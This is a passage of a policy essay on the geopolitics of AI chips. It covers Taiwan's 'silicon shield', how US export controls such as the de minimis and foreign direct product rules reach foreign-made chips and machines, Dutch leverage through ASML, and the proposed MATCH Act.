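Beijing claimed Taiwan long before the island made chips. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, Sherry Hsiao (2026) argues that Beijing wants unification regardless of any economic benefit, and that Xi Jinping has tied his personal legacy to it. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chinese state media reported that Xi had called Taiwan the most important issue in U.S.-China relations.

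Economic loss could still deter a government with these priorities, but the loss would have to be very large, and China now has fewer AI chips to lose. American export controls have cut Chinese companies off from most of the best accelerators that TSMC makes. Taiwan is adding its own restrictions. Its economy minister said in October 2026 that sending restricted AI hardware to China would become a criminal offence, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. Chinese regulators are also considering banning companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign foundries, including TSMC, for their advanced chips. If Beijing adopts the ban, China will already have given up some of the chips it could lose in a war.

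A war would still cut China off from some chips. It still buys some from TSMC, and American officials say smugglers have brought it billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. A war would also disrupt much of China's other trade. That wider damage is closer to Addison's original idea, and it probably deters Beijing more than the loss of accelerators does.

The export controls may even have given China a reason to attack. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, point out that stopping Taiwan's production would now hurt American AI far more than Chinese AI. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive lead, they might see an attack as a way both to take Taiwan and to slow their rival. An attack would slow American AI less as TSMC's plants in America became more self-sufficient, so Beijing would have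 a reason to act early. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick did not expect that self-sufficiency before 2030.

This depends on several beliefs that Chinese leaders may not hold. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick acknowledge that political considerations matter most to Beijing, that China's economy is fragile, that its armed forces have had corruption scandals and little combat experience, and that Xi may think talk of human-level AI is exaggerated. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis goes further and says that the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance less for Beijing than for Washington. But its evidence that China is learning to manage without TSMC also supports Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument, because China would have less reason to spare TSMC's factories if it no longer relied on them.

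### What would happen to the factories?

China would be unlikely to capture a working chip industry. The plants need parts and servicing from ASML, Japanese photoresist, American equipment and software, and thousands of engineers who might flee or refuse to work. Foreign governments could cut off the supplies even if the buildings survived the fighting. Capturing the plants is therefore a weak motive for an invasion. Depriving the United States of their chips is a more achievable aim, because the plants would only have to stop running.

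Some commentators propose that Taiwan destroy TSMC's factories if China attacks, so that China could not use them. SemiWiki says this "Broken Nest" proposal has a fair share of critics. The threat might deter a government that wanted the factories, but it would not deter one that wanted the island for political reasons. If China's aim was to hold back American AI, destroying the factories would help it. The factories would probably stop running anyway, so Taiwan would mainly be destroying its own chance of recovery.

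A blockade could leave the factories undamaged but without power, because Taiwan imports almost all its energy. Realtid's *Taiwans plan*, a Swedish report that draws on The Economist, describes a discussion in Taiwan about chip exports stopping in an attack or blockade. If China cut off energy imports, Taiwan's authorities would have to supply hospitals and other essential services before chip plants, which use a great deal of electricity. The United States would then start losing its supply of chips.

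### Would the United States fight for chips?

American policy on defending Taiwan is deliberately ambiguous. The United States neither promises to fight nor rules it out. Presidents have said very different things on the subject. George W. Bush made an unusually direct promise in 2001 to help defend Taiwan. Joe Biden said several times that American forces would defend the island, and each time officials added that policy had not changed.

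Trump has been less reassuring. In 2026 he said that he did not want anyone to move towards independence, and that delivery of a major arms package to Taiwan could depend on how relations with China progressed, according to the Taipei Times (2026). He was treating Taiwan's weapons as negotiable even though American AI companies needed Taiwan more than ever. Supporters of the shield can point to the record arms sale his administration had approved shortly before. Dependence may have helped Taiwan get that sale, but it did not make American arms supplies certain.

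In November 2026 Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, argued in Foreign Affairs that the United States could not win the AI race without Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips and assembles about 90 per cent of servers, according to UDN's *投書國際期刊！林佳龍直指美國「AI雄心」有賴台灣*. He wrote that even a large expansion of American manufacturing would meet only a small part of American demand for AI hardware. Voice of America (2026) reported that the State Department replied by praising Taiwan's democracy, its trade with the United States and TSMC's American investment, but the report included no remarks about defence.

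Goldstein (2026) answered the Taiwanese case a week later in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*. He argues that protecting TSMC's plants in Taiwan cannot justify American intervention, because the United States should not risk war with a highly motivated nuclear power over interests that are secondary for most Americans. He also warns that TSMC's investment in Arizona may come to look like a bribe for American protection.

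Goldstein's conclusion is stronger for an invasion than for a blockade. Let V be the value to the United States of continued Taiwanese supply, p the chance that the supply survives if America fights, and q the chance that it survives if America stays out. Chips then add (p − q) × V to the case for fighting. If the plants are likely to stop either way, fighting would improve the odds only slightly, so even an enormous V adds little.

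| Situation (invented figures) | Supply survives if America fights (p) | Supply survives if America stays out (q) | What chips add to the case for fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | 15% | 5% | 10% of V |
| Blockade, with the plants intact | 70% | 20% | 50% of V |

Washington might have other reasons to fight, such as keeping TSMC's engineers out of Chinese hands or reassuring Japan. But the formula suggests that chips are a better reason to prevent a war than to join one, because before a war the whole supply can still be saved. Washington could try to prevent a war by selling Taiwan weapons or by making concessions to Beijing at Taiwan's expense.

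Lin seems aware of this danger. After Elon Musk predicted tension between the United States and China over a country "whose name begins with the letter T", Lin replied that Taiwan was not "a bargaining chip that the great powers can trade", according to Fakti.bg's *Taiwan Should Not Be Viewed Solely Through the Lens of US-China Relations*. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis recommends that Washington use its dependence to make a business case for stability in the Taiwan Strait, both at home and to Beijing. The case should be easier to make at home, since Beijing may not mind if American AI companies run short of chips.

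### Moving the factories

Dependence also gives Washington a reason to make the chips somewhere safer. Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term. But David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told a Taipei forum that the United States would rely heavily on Taiwan for many years, and he dismissed rumours that it could manage alone within 18 months (reported in Fan (2026), *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). He still wants companies to move production faster and to include packaging, circuit boards and older chips. He also wants Taiwan to spend more on its own defence.

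Juan Fernando Herrera Ramos, a lawyer who lives in Taiwan, argues in Ketagalan Media that factories abroad strengthen the shield. They give American workers, investors and politicians something to lose in a war in the Taiwan Strait, while Taiwan keeps the newest technology and the engineers who develop it. Goldstein expects much the same effect but considers it a danger. Both may overestimate the effect, because the owners and workers of an American plant have much less of a stake in Taiwan's safety once the plant can run without Taiwanese packaging and research. Herrera Ramos accepts that the shield would weaken if Washington pushed hard enough to close the technological gap.

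Taiwan tries to keep TSMC's foreign plants behind its domestic ones by restricting what the company can make abroad. An N-1 rule keeps foreign plants at least one generation behind N, the newest process in use in Taiwan, and an N-2 rule keeps them at least two behind. Chipmakers label each new generation of their manufacturing process with a smaller number, so 2 nanometres is newer than 3. TSMC's next processes are A16 and A14, where the A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre.

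Taiwan has wavered on this policy. In late 2024 the Taipei Times described an N-1 limit as Taiwanese law. A few months later the economy minister, J.W. Kuo, called such limits "old-time rules" and said companies should be free to pursue profitable business abroad, according to TechSpot. Parliament then amended the Statute for Industrial Innovation in 2025. Under the new Article 22, large investments abroad need the economy ministry's approval, and the authorities can attach conditions on grounds such as national security, Heise's *Now official* reported. The text published by the Ministry of Economic Affairs left the Cabinet to decide when the article would take effect.

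The premier described the policy as N-1 at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*, but Taiwanese officials later began to speak of N-2. The difference depends partly on how they count process generations. TSMC's chairman calls A14 the second generation of the transistor design that the company first used at 2 nanometres, according to Focus Taiwan's *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028* (2026). That would make A16 a variant of the 2-nanometre process. The table shows how far behind three foreign plants would be if A14 production starts in Taiwan in 2028 as planned.

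| Plant | Process | Gap in 2028 if A16 is a variant | Gap in 2028 if A16 is a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Arizona plant | 4 nm | 3 generations | 4 generations |
| Second plant in Kumamoto, Japan | 3 nm | 2 generations | 3 generations |
| Second Arizona plant, as planned in 2024 | 3 nm and 2 nm | 1 generation for 2 nm | 2 generations for 2 nm |

The ministry approved the 3-nanometre process for Kumamoto in March 2026, and production should begin in 2028 (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab*, 2026). That fits an N-2 rule whether or not officials treat A16 as a full generation. Making 2-nanometre chips in Arizona by 2028 would fit only if they did. In July TSMC announced four more Arizona plants that would use 2-nanometre and more advanced processes (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona*, 2026).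 The government responded that it would work to keep the most advanced technology in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026). The government can probably allow these plants and still claim to apply N-2 if they open late enough.

The rule protects Taiwan's position in AI less than its name suggests. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators use a 4-nanometre process, which TSMC already runs in Arizona, so a plant two generations behind can still make very good AI chips. American companies depend on Taiwan mainly because most of the capacity and packaging are there. The ministry seems to recognise this. It also wants to keep the largest manufacturing capacity and the most complete supplier network in Taiwan, according to The Tribune's *Taiwan clears USD 44 billion in TSMC investments for United States expansion*.

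### Why a shield is different from an embargo

The silicon shield requires no action from Taipei. If a Chinese attack cut off the chip supply, Americans would blame China and have a reason to help Taiwan, but they would blame Taipei if it withheld chips to win a concession.

An embargo would also remove the interest that the shield relies on, which is America's commercial interest in protecting its supply of chips. During the embargo there would be no supply to protect, and afterwards the United States would value Taiwanese supply less because Taipei might cut it off again. Taiwan would meanwhile have antagonised the only country likely to fight for it, giving China an excellent opportunity to start a blockade.

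Even an unfulfilled threat to withhold chips would hurt Taiwan, since it would help the Americans who want to move the industry elsewhere. In the 1950s, the United States paid extra for domestic uranium even though Belgium had not threatened to stop deliveries. Lin avoids this risk by presenting Taiwan as a partner. In UDN's long account of his article, he supports American efforts to make more chips at home, offers help with securing AI hardware and developing testing standards, and never suggests that Taiwan might withhold anything.

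The warning about a blockade is a partial exception. China would cause the power shortage, but Taiwanese officials would decide who got the remaining electricity, and they could shut the chip plants early to press Washington to act sooner. Realtid's headline calls this a plan to bully the United States. The warning is still much more believable than a threat of an embargo, because almost any government would supply its hospitals before its exporters, and Beijing would get most of the blame.

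Taipei can also use a milder form of denial because it controls TSMC's investments abroad. Delaying a plant in Arizona would slow the effort to replace Taiwan as a supplier, while American companies could still buy the newest chips from Taiwan. By September 2026 the economy ministry had approved $44 billion of the $265 billion that TSMC plans to invest in Arizona. TSMC will need the ministry's permission for most of the rest.

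## How does American law reach chips and machines made abroad?

TSMC needs Taiwan's permission to invest abroad. It also needs American permission for some sales from its plants in Taiwan, even when no American company takes part, because the Export Administration Regulations cover many goods that foreign companies make outside the United States. These regulations, which the Commerce Department writes and enforces through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), give Washington much of its counter-leverage over the chipmaking allies.

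An item can require a licence under the Export Administration Regulations only if it is "subject to" them, which means that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over it. Many items that are subject to the regulations still don't need a licence for a particular buyer or destination. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* contains two tests that can bring a foreign product under American jurisdiction. The de minimis rule depends on what the product contains, and the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) depends on how it was made.

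### The de minimis rule

Under the de minimis rule, BIS controls a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value. Content counts as controlled if it would need a licence when shipped from the United States to the same destination, according to *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), an exporters' guide from a Japanese compliance software company. The controlled share of the same machine can therefore vary by destination.

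A $200 million machine with $30 million of controlled American content has a 15 per cent American share. The rule does not normally cover such a machine, because the usual threshold is 25 per cent. It does cover the machine if the destination is Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, where the threshold is 10 per cent. If the maker replaced $10 million of the American parts with foreign ones, the share would fall to exactly 10 per cent and the rule would no longer cover exports to those four countries either.

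Some products have a threshold of zero, so any amount of the specified American content makes them subject to American law. For example, certain chipmaking machines bound for China can be covered because they contain a single American chip of a listed type.

### The foreign direct product rule

The FDPR sets no minimum percentage of American content. Even if the maker of the $200 million machine replaced all its American parts, the machine could still be a "direct product" of American technology or software, for example if engineers developed it from controlled American technical data. The rule could also apply if the machine came from a plant whose main equipment was itself a direct product of American technology, wherever that equipment was built.

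Since December 2024, American law has also reached some chipmaking equipment by a third route, which applies when the machine contains a chip from a plant that uses American technology. Almost every chip plant does, so a small controller chip made in Taiwan could put a Dutch machine under American jurisdiction. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the rule's wording covers effectively every chip in the world.

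Besides this link to American technology, each version of the FDPR requires a particular destination, use or type of buyer, and most apply only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, about it.

### From Huawei to chipmaking equipment

Older versions of the FDPR mainly covered military, space and other national-security goods. In May 2020 BIS wrote one aimed at the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. It covered chips made to Huawei's own designs, but Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies. In August BIS extended the rule to anything made with the listed American technology if Huawei or one of its listed affiliates took part in the deal. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei, one of its largest customers, that September.

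The table shows how BIS extended both tests over the next four years.

| Date | What the rules reached | Exemption for allies |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Products made with listed American technology, in deals involving Huawei | None |
| October 2022 | AI accelerators for China and products for Chinese supercomputers | None |
| October 2023 | Some DUV lithography machines with any controlled American content, for advanced chip plants | Countries that control the same machines themselves |
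| December 2024 | More chipmaking equipment for China, including machines containing a chip made with American technology | 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan |
| December 2024 | HBM for China | None |

The exemptions cover machines but not chips, so they help the Netherlands and Japan more than Taiwan and South Korea, which were not among the 33 exempt countries. The exemptions also depend on where the machine is shipped from. Under the 2024 equipment rules, a Dutch company can ship covered equipment from the Netherlands without an American licence, but might need one to ship the same machine from a subsidiary in Singapore.

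Exempt countries were expected to have controls of their own. Japan added advanced lithography machines to its control list in July 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis U.S. content*, and the Netherlands had announced similar licensing a month earlier. The two governments could therefore make their own export decisions as long as those decisions roughly matched what the United States wanted. Their controls were still looser in places. Unlike the United States, neither country stopped its citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip plants, as Kilcrease (2025) notes in *Choking on Export Controls?*.

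### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world. It also extended the FDPR to the weights of AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended several versions of the foreign direct product rule to companies at least half owned by companies on its export-restriction lists. It suspended this change in November for a year, and in September 2026 the American and Chinese governments announced that the suspension would continue until January 2027. Washington was thus willing to give up part of the rule's reach in negotiations with China.

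The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule and introduced a licence requirement for accelerators going to data centres anywhere that sell large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this control has no de minimis level and applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 of them.

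BIS had previously said that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, and it had supported a bill to change this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore concludes that BIS appears to be claiming more authority with the new rule than it did before.

The November rule also makes foreign chip plants do more checking. TSMC and Samsung must presume that an advanced logic chip is for AI data centres unless they can show otherwise, and they now have fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer is based in certain countries. Designers based in Taiwan can still obtain "authorized" status, which makes the presumption easier to overcome, but those based in Israel cannot, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

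Under a surviving part of the Diffusion Rule, the FDPR for advanced chips applies to every destination, so an accelerator that TSMC makes is under American jurisdiction wherever it goes. That jurisdiction covers even a sale to a data centre in Taiwan, because the regulations also apply to a change of user within one country. BIS does not currently require a licence for ordinary sales to Taiwanese, South Korean or Dutch data centres, but it could start requiring one through a rule that takes effect on publication.

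If an ally refused to forgo frontier AI, Washington could forbid TSMC to supply it with the accelerators needed for large training runs. Even Taiwan would need American permission to use chips made on its own soil.

### The American inputs behind the rules

The rules have force because foreign companies cannot easily do without American technology. Chip designers rely on software from Synopsys, Cadence and the American arm of Siemens. They usually rent it, and the regulations control licence renewal keys in the same way as the software itself. A new restriction could therefore disable a customer's existing software when its current key expires.

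ASML depends on its Cymer division, which develops and builds the light source for its machines in San Diego (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). Owning Cymer doesn't protect ASML from American export controls, because anything shipped abroad from an American factory is an American export. The United States could not build the machines alone either, because their optics come from Zeiss in Germany.

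Chip plants also need metrology equipment, which measures patterns on the wafer and detects defects. KLA, another Californian company, is the leading supplier. Applied Materials and Lam Research make many of the machines that add and remove layers of material. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix use equipment from all three suppliers and need spare parts to keep it running.

American law also reaches foreign chipmaking through the American engineers who work in it. Under the U.S. Persons Rule, BIS can require Americans to get a licence for certain work abroad, even when no American product is involved. In October 2022 it applied the rule to work that supports advanced chipmaking in China.

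Unlike the other inputs, the information in a published patent is outside the export regulations, so using it does not trigger the FDPR. The patent's owner can sue for infringement, but that is a private right and not an export control. Unpublished know-how does give BIS jurisdiction, and companies often receive it along with a patent licence.

### Why foreign companies comply

For each violation, BIS can impose a civil fine of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An illegal sale of the $200 million machine could therefore cost its maker $400 million. Criminal penalties reach $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

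In April 2023 an American maker of hard drives and its Singapore subsidiary agreed to pay $300 million for breaking the Huawei rule. According to Hamamoto, the case involved about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion. BIS had jurisdiction because foreign plants had made the drives with equipment derived from American technology. In February 2026 an American equipment maker and its South Korean subsidiary agreed to pay $252 million over American-made tools that went to China through South Korea.

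Both of these companies had American parents, which BIS could pursue in the United States, so the cases do not show that it could collect such a fine from a wholly foreign company. But BIS can issue a denial order, which bans a company from dealing in anything subject to the regulations, or put the company on the Entity List, which requires suppliers to get licences to deal with it. Either measure could deprive TSMC of spare parts and software, or ASML of light sources. TSMC's decision to give up Huawei as a customer is better evidence than these cases that foreign companies take this danger seriously.

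### Where the reach ends

American officials can carry out investigations and inspections abroad, but under the regulations they must respect the host country's laws as far as possible. In practice, they also need its cooperation. A government could make violations much harder to find by withholding help, without openly defying Washington. CSIS reports that an American official told Reuters after the October 2022 controls that they would "lose effectiveness over time" if other countries did not join.

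A foreign government can also order its companies to disobey American controls. Under the regulations, obeying another country's law does not excuse a company from obeying American law, so it may have to break one of them. This happened in 1982, when President Reagan extended American controls to European companies supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, and Britain and France ordered companies to fulfil their contracts. Washington cut some of them off from American oil and gas technology, but Reagan lifted the controls within five months. The European governments had largely stood together, and the dispute was damaging NATO.

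Blocking laws have been less effective when companies had more to lose. The EU's blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many large European companies left Iran anyway because the American market was worth more to them. The statute does not list the Export Administration Regulations, so it would not currently protect ASML.

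The Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU law in force since December 2023, applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change its policy. The European Commission investigates, normally for up to four months. Member states then have about two months to decide, by a qualified majority, whether coercion is taking place. If talks fail, the EU can respond with tariffs, export controls, or limits on services, investment, public contracts and intellectual property rights.

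A threat to cut off ASML's American parts unless the Netherlands changed its export policy would arguably meet this definition. The EU could then retaliate against American software and cloud companies, which would put far more American business at risk than the Netherlands could alone. But this would take at least half a year, and other EU members would have to risk American counter-retaliation over a Dutch dispute. Bradford, Li and Waxman, in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, expect Europe to keep relying largely on national measures even as it tries to build a common strategy. Taiwan and South Korea don't belong to a similar bloc that could retaliate on their behalf.

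Companies can also try to remove American technology from their products. The 25 per cent threshold encourages them to do this gradually, since a machine is no longer covered once its American share falls from 30 per cent to 25. Under a zero threshold or the FDPR, replacing most of the American technology achieves nothing. These stricter rules therefore discourage small substitutions but make a supply chain with no American technology more valuable. For ASML, that would mean replacing the San Diego light source and every chip made with American tools, which is hardly practical today. Chinese companies have a much stronger reason to try, since American rules already deny them the best equipment.

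### Can Washington order an ally to supply it?

These regulations can stop a shipment or attach conditions to it, but they don't oblige a company to make or ship anything. They define a re-export as a shipment from one foreign country to another, which excludes a delivery from Taiwan to the United States. If Taipei stopped TSMC from shipping accelerators to American customers, it would not break any American export rule. Presidents have used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies in the United States fill government orders first. The act might help secure wafers from TSMC's plant in Arizona, but it could not compel production in Taiwan.

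Washington would therefore have to retaliate, and its strongest option would be to ban American parts and software from TSMC. The threat might deter Taipei from an embargo, but carrying it out would slow or stop TSMC's plants. American companies would then lose any chance of getting their chips soon, and TSMC would lose its remaining customers.

The threat is more useful against South Korea. SK Hynix and Samsung could withhold HBM at fairly low cost by making ordinary memory instead, but they need American equipment and spare parts to make either kind, so Washington could disrupt production of both. That would also hurt American phone and computer makers, which are already short of memory.

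Other forms of retaliation would hurt the United States less. The November 2026 rule warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips and a lower status in the American export system. Washington could also use these measures against an ally that withheld supplies.

The American government could also restrict access to American AI models. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models for users outside the United States, and Casteels reports that the cut-off lasted nearly three weeks. An ally that had forgone frontier AI would be especially exposed because it would have no comparable model of its own.

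CSIS finds that none of the allies has a meaningful equivalent to the FDPR. The Netherlands can refuse to let a lithography machine leave the country, but once TSMC has installed it, Dutch law does not control the chips it prints. With its own version of the FDPR, the Dutch government could in theory claim jurisdiction over nearly every advanced processor in the world. It could then threaten American chip supplies much sooner than it could by halting exports of new machines. But it would have to make TSMC obey, and its main way to do that would be to stop ASML from servicing the machines.

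## Has ASML given the Netherlands bargaining power?

The Netherlands has never tried to keep ASML's machines from American customers. Its disputes with Washington have been about China, where the United States wants ASML to sell and service fewer machines. Because Washington wants it to turn business away, the Netherlands has export leverage, as West Germany had in the dispute over Brazil.

### The EUV licence of 2019

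In 2019 ASML was about to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer for the first time. The machine's American content was below the de minimis threshold, so Washington could not simply forbid the sale. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, by amuse on X, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with Prime Minister Mark Rutte. American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed.

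The source is a partisan newsletter that wants presidents to keep control of such bargaining, so it may exaggerate how easily Pompeo succeeded. But IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) also describes heavy American pressure and a last-minute Dutch block. Neither mentions the Netherlands receiving anything in return.

### Bargaining over DUV machines

Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines, which they could still buy. The best of these are immersion machines, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* reconstructs the negotiations over them between 2022 and 2024.

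In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of eleven types of American chipmaking equipment, then asked its allies to adopt equivalent rules. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said in November that the United States could not simply impose changes, because "the Americans need us too". Biden raised the subject with Rutte in January 2023. Later that month Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, concluded a deal with the Dutch that neither side published.

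Dutch controls followed in June, based on overlay, a measure of how precisely a machine lines up each new pattern with the one beneath it. Machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less needed a licence, which covered ASML's three most advanced immersion models. In October Washington claimed jurisdiction over less precise Dutch machines, with an overlay of up to 2.4 nanometres, if they were going to advanced chip plants. The Dutch extended their own controls to those machines in September 2024. According to amuse on X, ASML then told shareholders that The Hague would replace Washington as the licensing authority for two models.

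The Dutch government gained some time during these negotiations. In September 2023 it gave ASML licences to keep shipping the newly controlled machines to China until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines there in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023. American officials objected once they learned of the licences, and in January 2024 the Dutch revoked the licences for two models.

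The Dutch government was surprised by how much ASML was selling to China, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded its chief executive, Peter Wennink. Some of what looks like successful Dutch bargaining was therefore ASML filling orders while it could. A government will struggle to use machine exports as leverage if it does not know how many machines are leaving the country.

The United States had also put its own toolmakers at a disadvantage, Lam Research most of all, with its October 2022 rules. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official responsible for them, publicly called the rules a "down payment". They also addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition equipment was helping Chinese companies manage without EUV. Dylan doubts that the rules were much of a concession, because Washington would not have imposed them unless it expected them to hold back Chinese chipmaking.

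### What the negotiators remembered

Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials involved in the talks. Dylan then coded their answers to questions such as whether the Dutch would have acted on the same timetable without American pressure. The study uses ASML as a "most likely" case because it is about as strong a chokepoint as a middle-sized country could hope to have. If ASML gave the Dutch little leverage, weaker chokepoints should give other countries even less.

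The interviews indicated that the Dutch would not have acted without American pressure. One former American official said the Netherlands acted "because the United States was forcing them to". Another described the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which Washington could have used from the start to claim jurisdiction over ASML's machines, as a "pistol on the table". The officials attributed Washington's restraint mainly to Biden's commitment to alliances, though some also feared that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products. None of the Americans named Dutch retaliation as a reason for delay.

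This evidence is useful but limited. Dylan's article is a preview of a longer paper and does not give the number of interviewees, so "none" could refer to a few people or to dozens. The officials also spoke after ASML's surge in Chinese sales had embarrassed them, which may have made them regret their patience. They may also prefer to remember their choice not to coerce an ally as a principled one.

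Dylan argues that leverage comes from the risk that the weaker country will cut off supplies, and by that standard the Dutch had very little. But a country can also influence others by cooperating slowly or reluctantly, and the American officials clearly valued willing cooperation. Dylan gives the delays little weight because the two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance. An agreed delay is still a concession if one side wanted to move faster, and several of the American officials said they should have moved faster.

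According to Dylan, a middle-sized power needs to meet three conditions to have meaningful leverage:

1. It controls a chokepoint that the leading powers cannot easily replace.
2. Losing access would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand escalation for long enough, whether in the same industry or in other areas such as finance and security.

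The Netherlands meets the first condition with EUV machines, though less clearly with DUV immersion machines, which Nikon also makes. The second condition is hard to apply because the American economy is more than twenty times the size of the Dutch one. The United States could lose more money and still be hurt less, so a better test would compare each country's loss with the size of its economy and the importance of the dispute.

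The Netherlands fails the third condition most clearly. ASML needs light sources from San Diego, and it makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, whose laboratories did early research on the technology. If the Netherlands withheld new machines, Washington could interrupt ASML's production long before the supply of AI accelerators fell. The Netherlands also relies on the United States for its defence.

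These conditions fit a country that wants to threaten an embargo, but they are too strict for one that only wants to resist a request. West Germany kept its contract with Brazil in 1977 without controlling anything the United States urgently needed, because Carter was unwilling to punish it severely. The Dutch won delays in 2023 for a similar reason. This kind of leverage depends heavily on who is president, and the Trump administration has been more willing to quarrel with European allies.

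### The claim that an EUV machine reached China

In mid-2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML he was concerned that one of its EUV machines might have reached China. ASML replied that it knew the location of all 340 it had made, including 26 that were no longer in use, and that none was in China. It said that it monitors the machines online and that only its own staff can transport them. It also denied ever sending China any component designed specifically for EUV.

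Lutnick had given ASML no evidence by early July, and none had become public, according to Hindustan Times' *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*. Some people who had heard the details called the claim "unverified" but "not unfounded". Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had gone to China, though some thought suppliers or other companies might have sent parts.

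The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in late June to defend his country's enforcement, and said afterwards that the government was not investigating the allegation. During the visit the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries in the AI supply chain. Some European officials and executives suspected that the American government was using the dispute to push ASML to move more of its business to America. No public evidence supports that suspicion either, but the allegation, though unproven, put the Dutch on the defensive while Congress was considering a new law against ASML's sales.

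### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other equipment-making allies a deadline to match American controls on sales to China. If they missed it, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment.

Reports of the deadline differ because the House and Senate have different texts. The House bill originally gave allies 150 days, according to FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The committee version extended this to 240 days. The table compares the committee version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), with the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware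 (MATCH) Act* (2026).

| | House committee text | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match American controls | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 60 days | Up to 90 days |
| DUV immersion machines covered | Those in specified export-control categories | All |
| Servicing at the listed Chinese plants | Needs a licence | Needs a licence, which officials would normally refuse |
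| When American controls apply | When an ally has not matched them | When officials also certify that diplomacy has failed and that delay would harm national security |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

Servicing covers almost any help with a machine, including repairs, software updates, training and remote advice. ASML's engineers would therefore need permission even to answer technical questions from the listed plants. Both texts partly exempt plants in China that foreign companies already own, which should help Samsung and SK Hynix.

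Both texts also require officials to tell Congress what incentives might persuade allies to adopt the controls. The Senate bill says an agreement reached with "positive incentives" is the best path to alignment with allies. Neither text names an incentive or provides money for one, but The Hague could use these clauses to ask for something in return.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the MATCH Act on 22 April, according to AIP's bill tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. Support grew in November, when Nvidia came under scrutiny over possible security breaches involving China. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. Negotiators had softened the restrictions on servicing to a licence requirement, according to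 Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it, so the deadline for allies was still uncertain.

### The American case

American toolmakers object that they have given up Chinese business their foreign rivals can still take. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are barred from servicing equipment in China's advanced chip plants, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are not, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* A House investigation found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers increased their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024.

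The bill's supporters also point out that China already uses DUV machines to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argues that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build an industry that eventually drives ASML out of the market.

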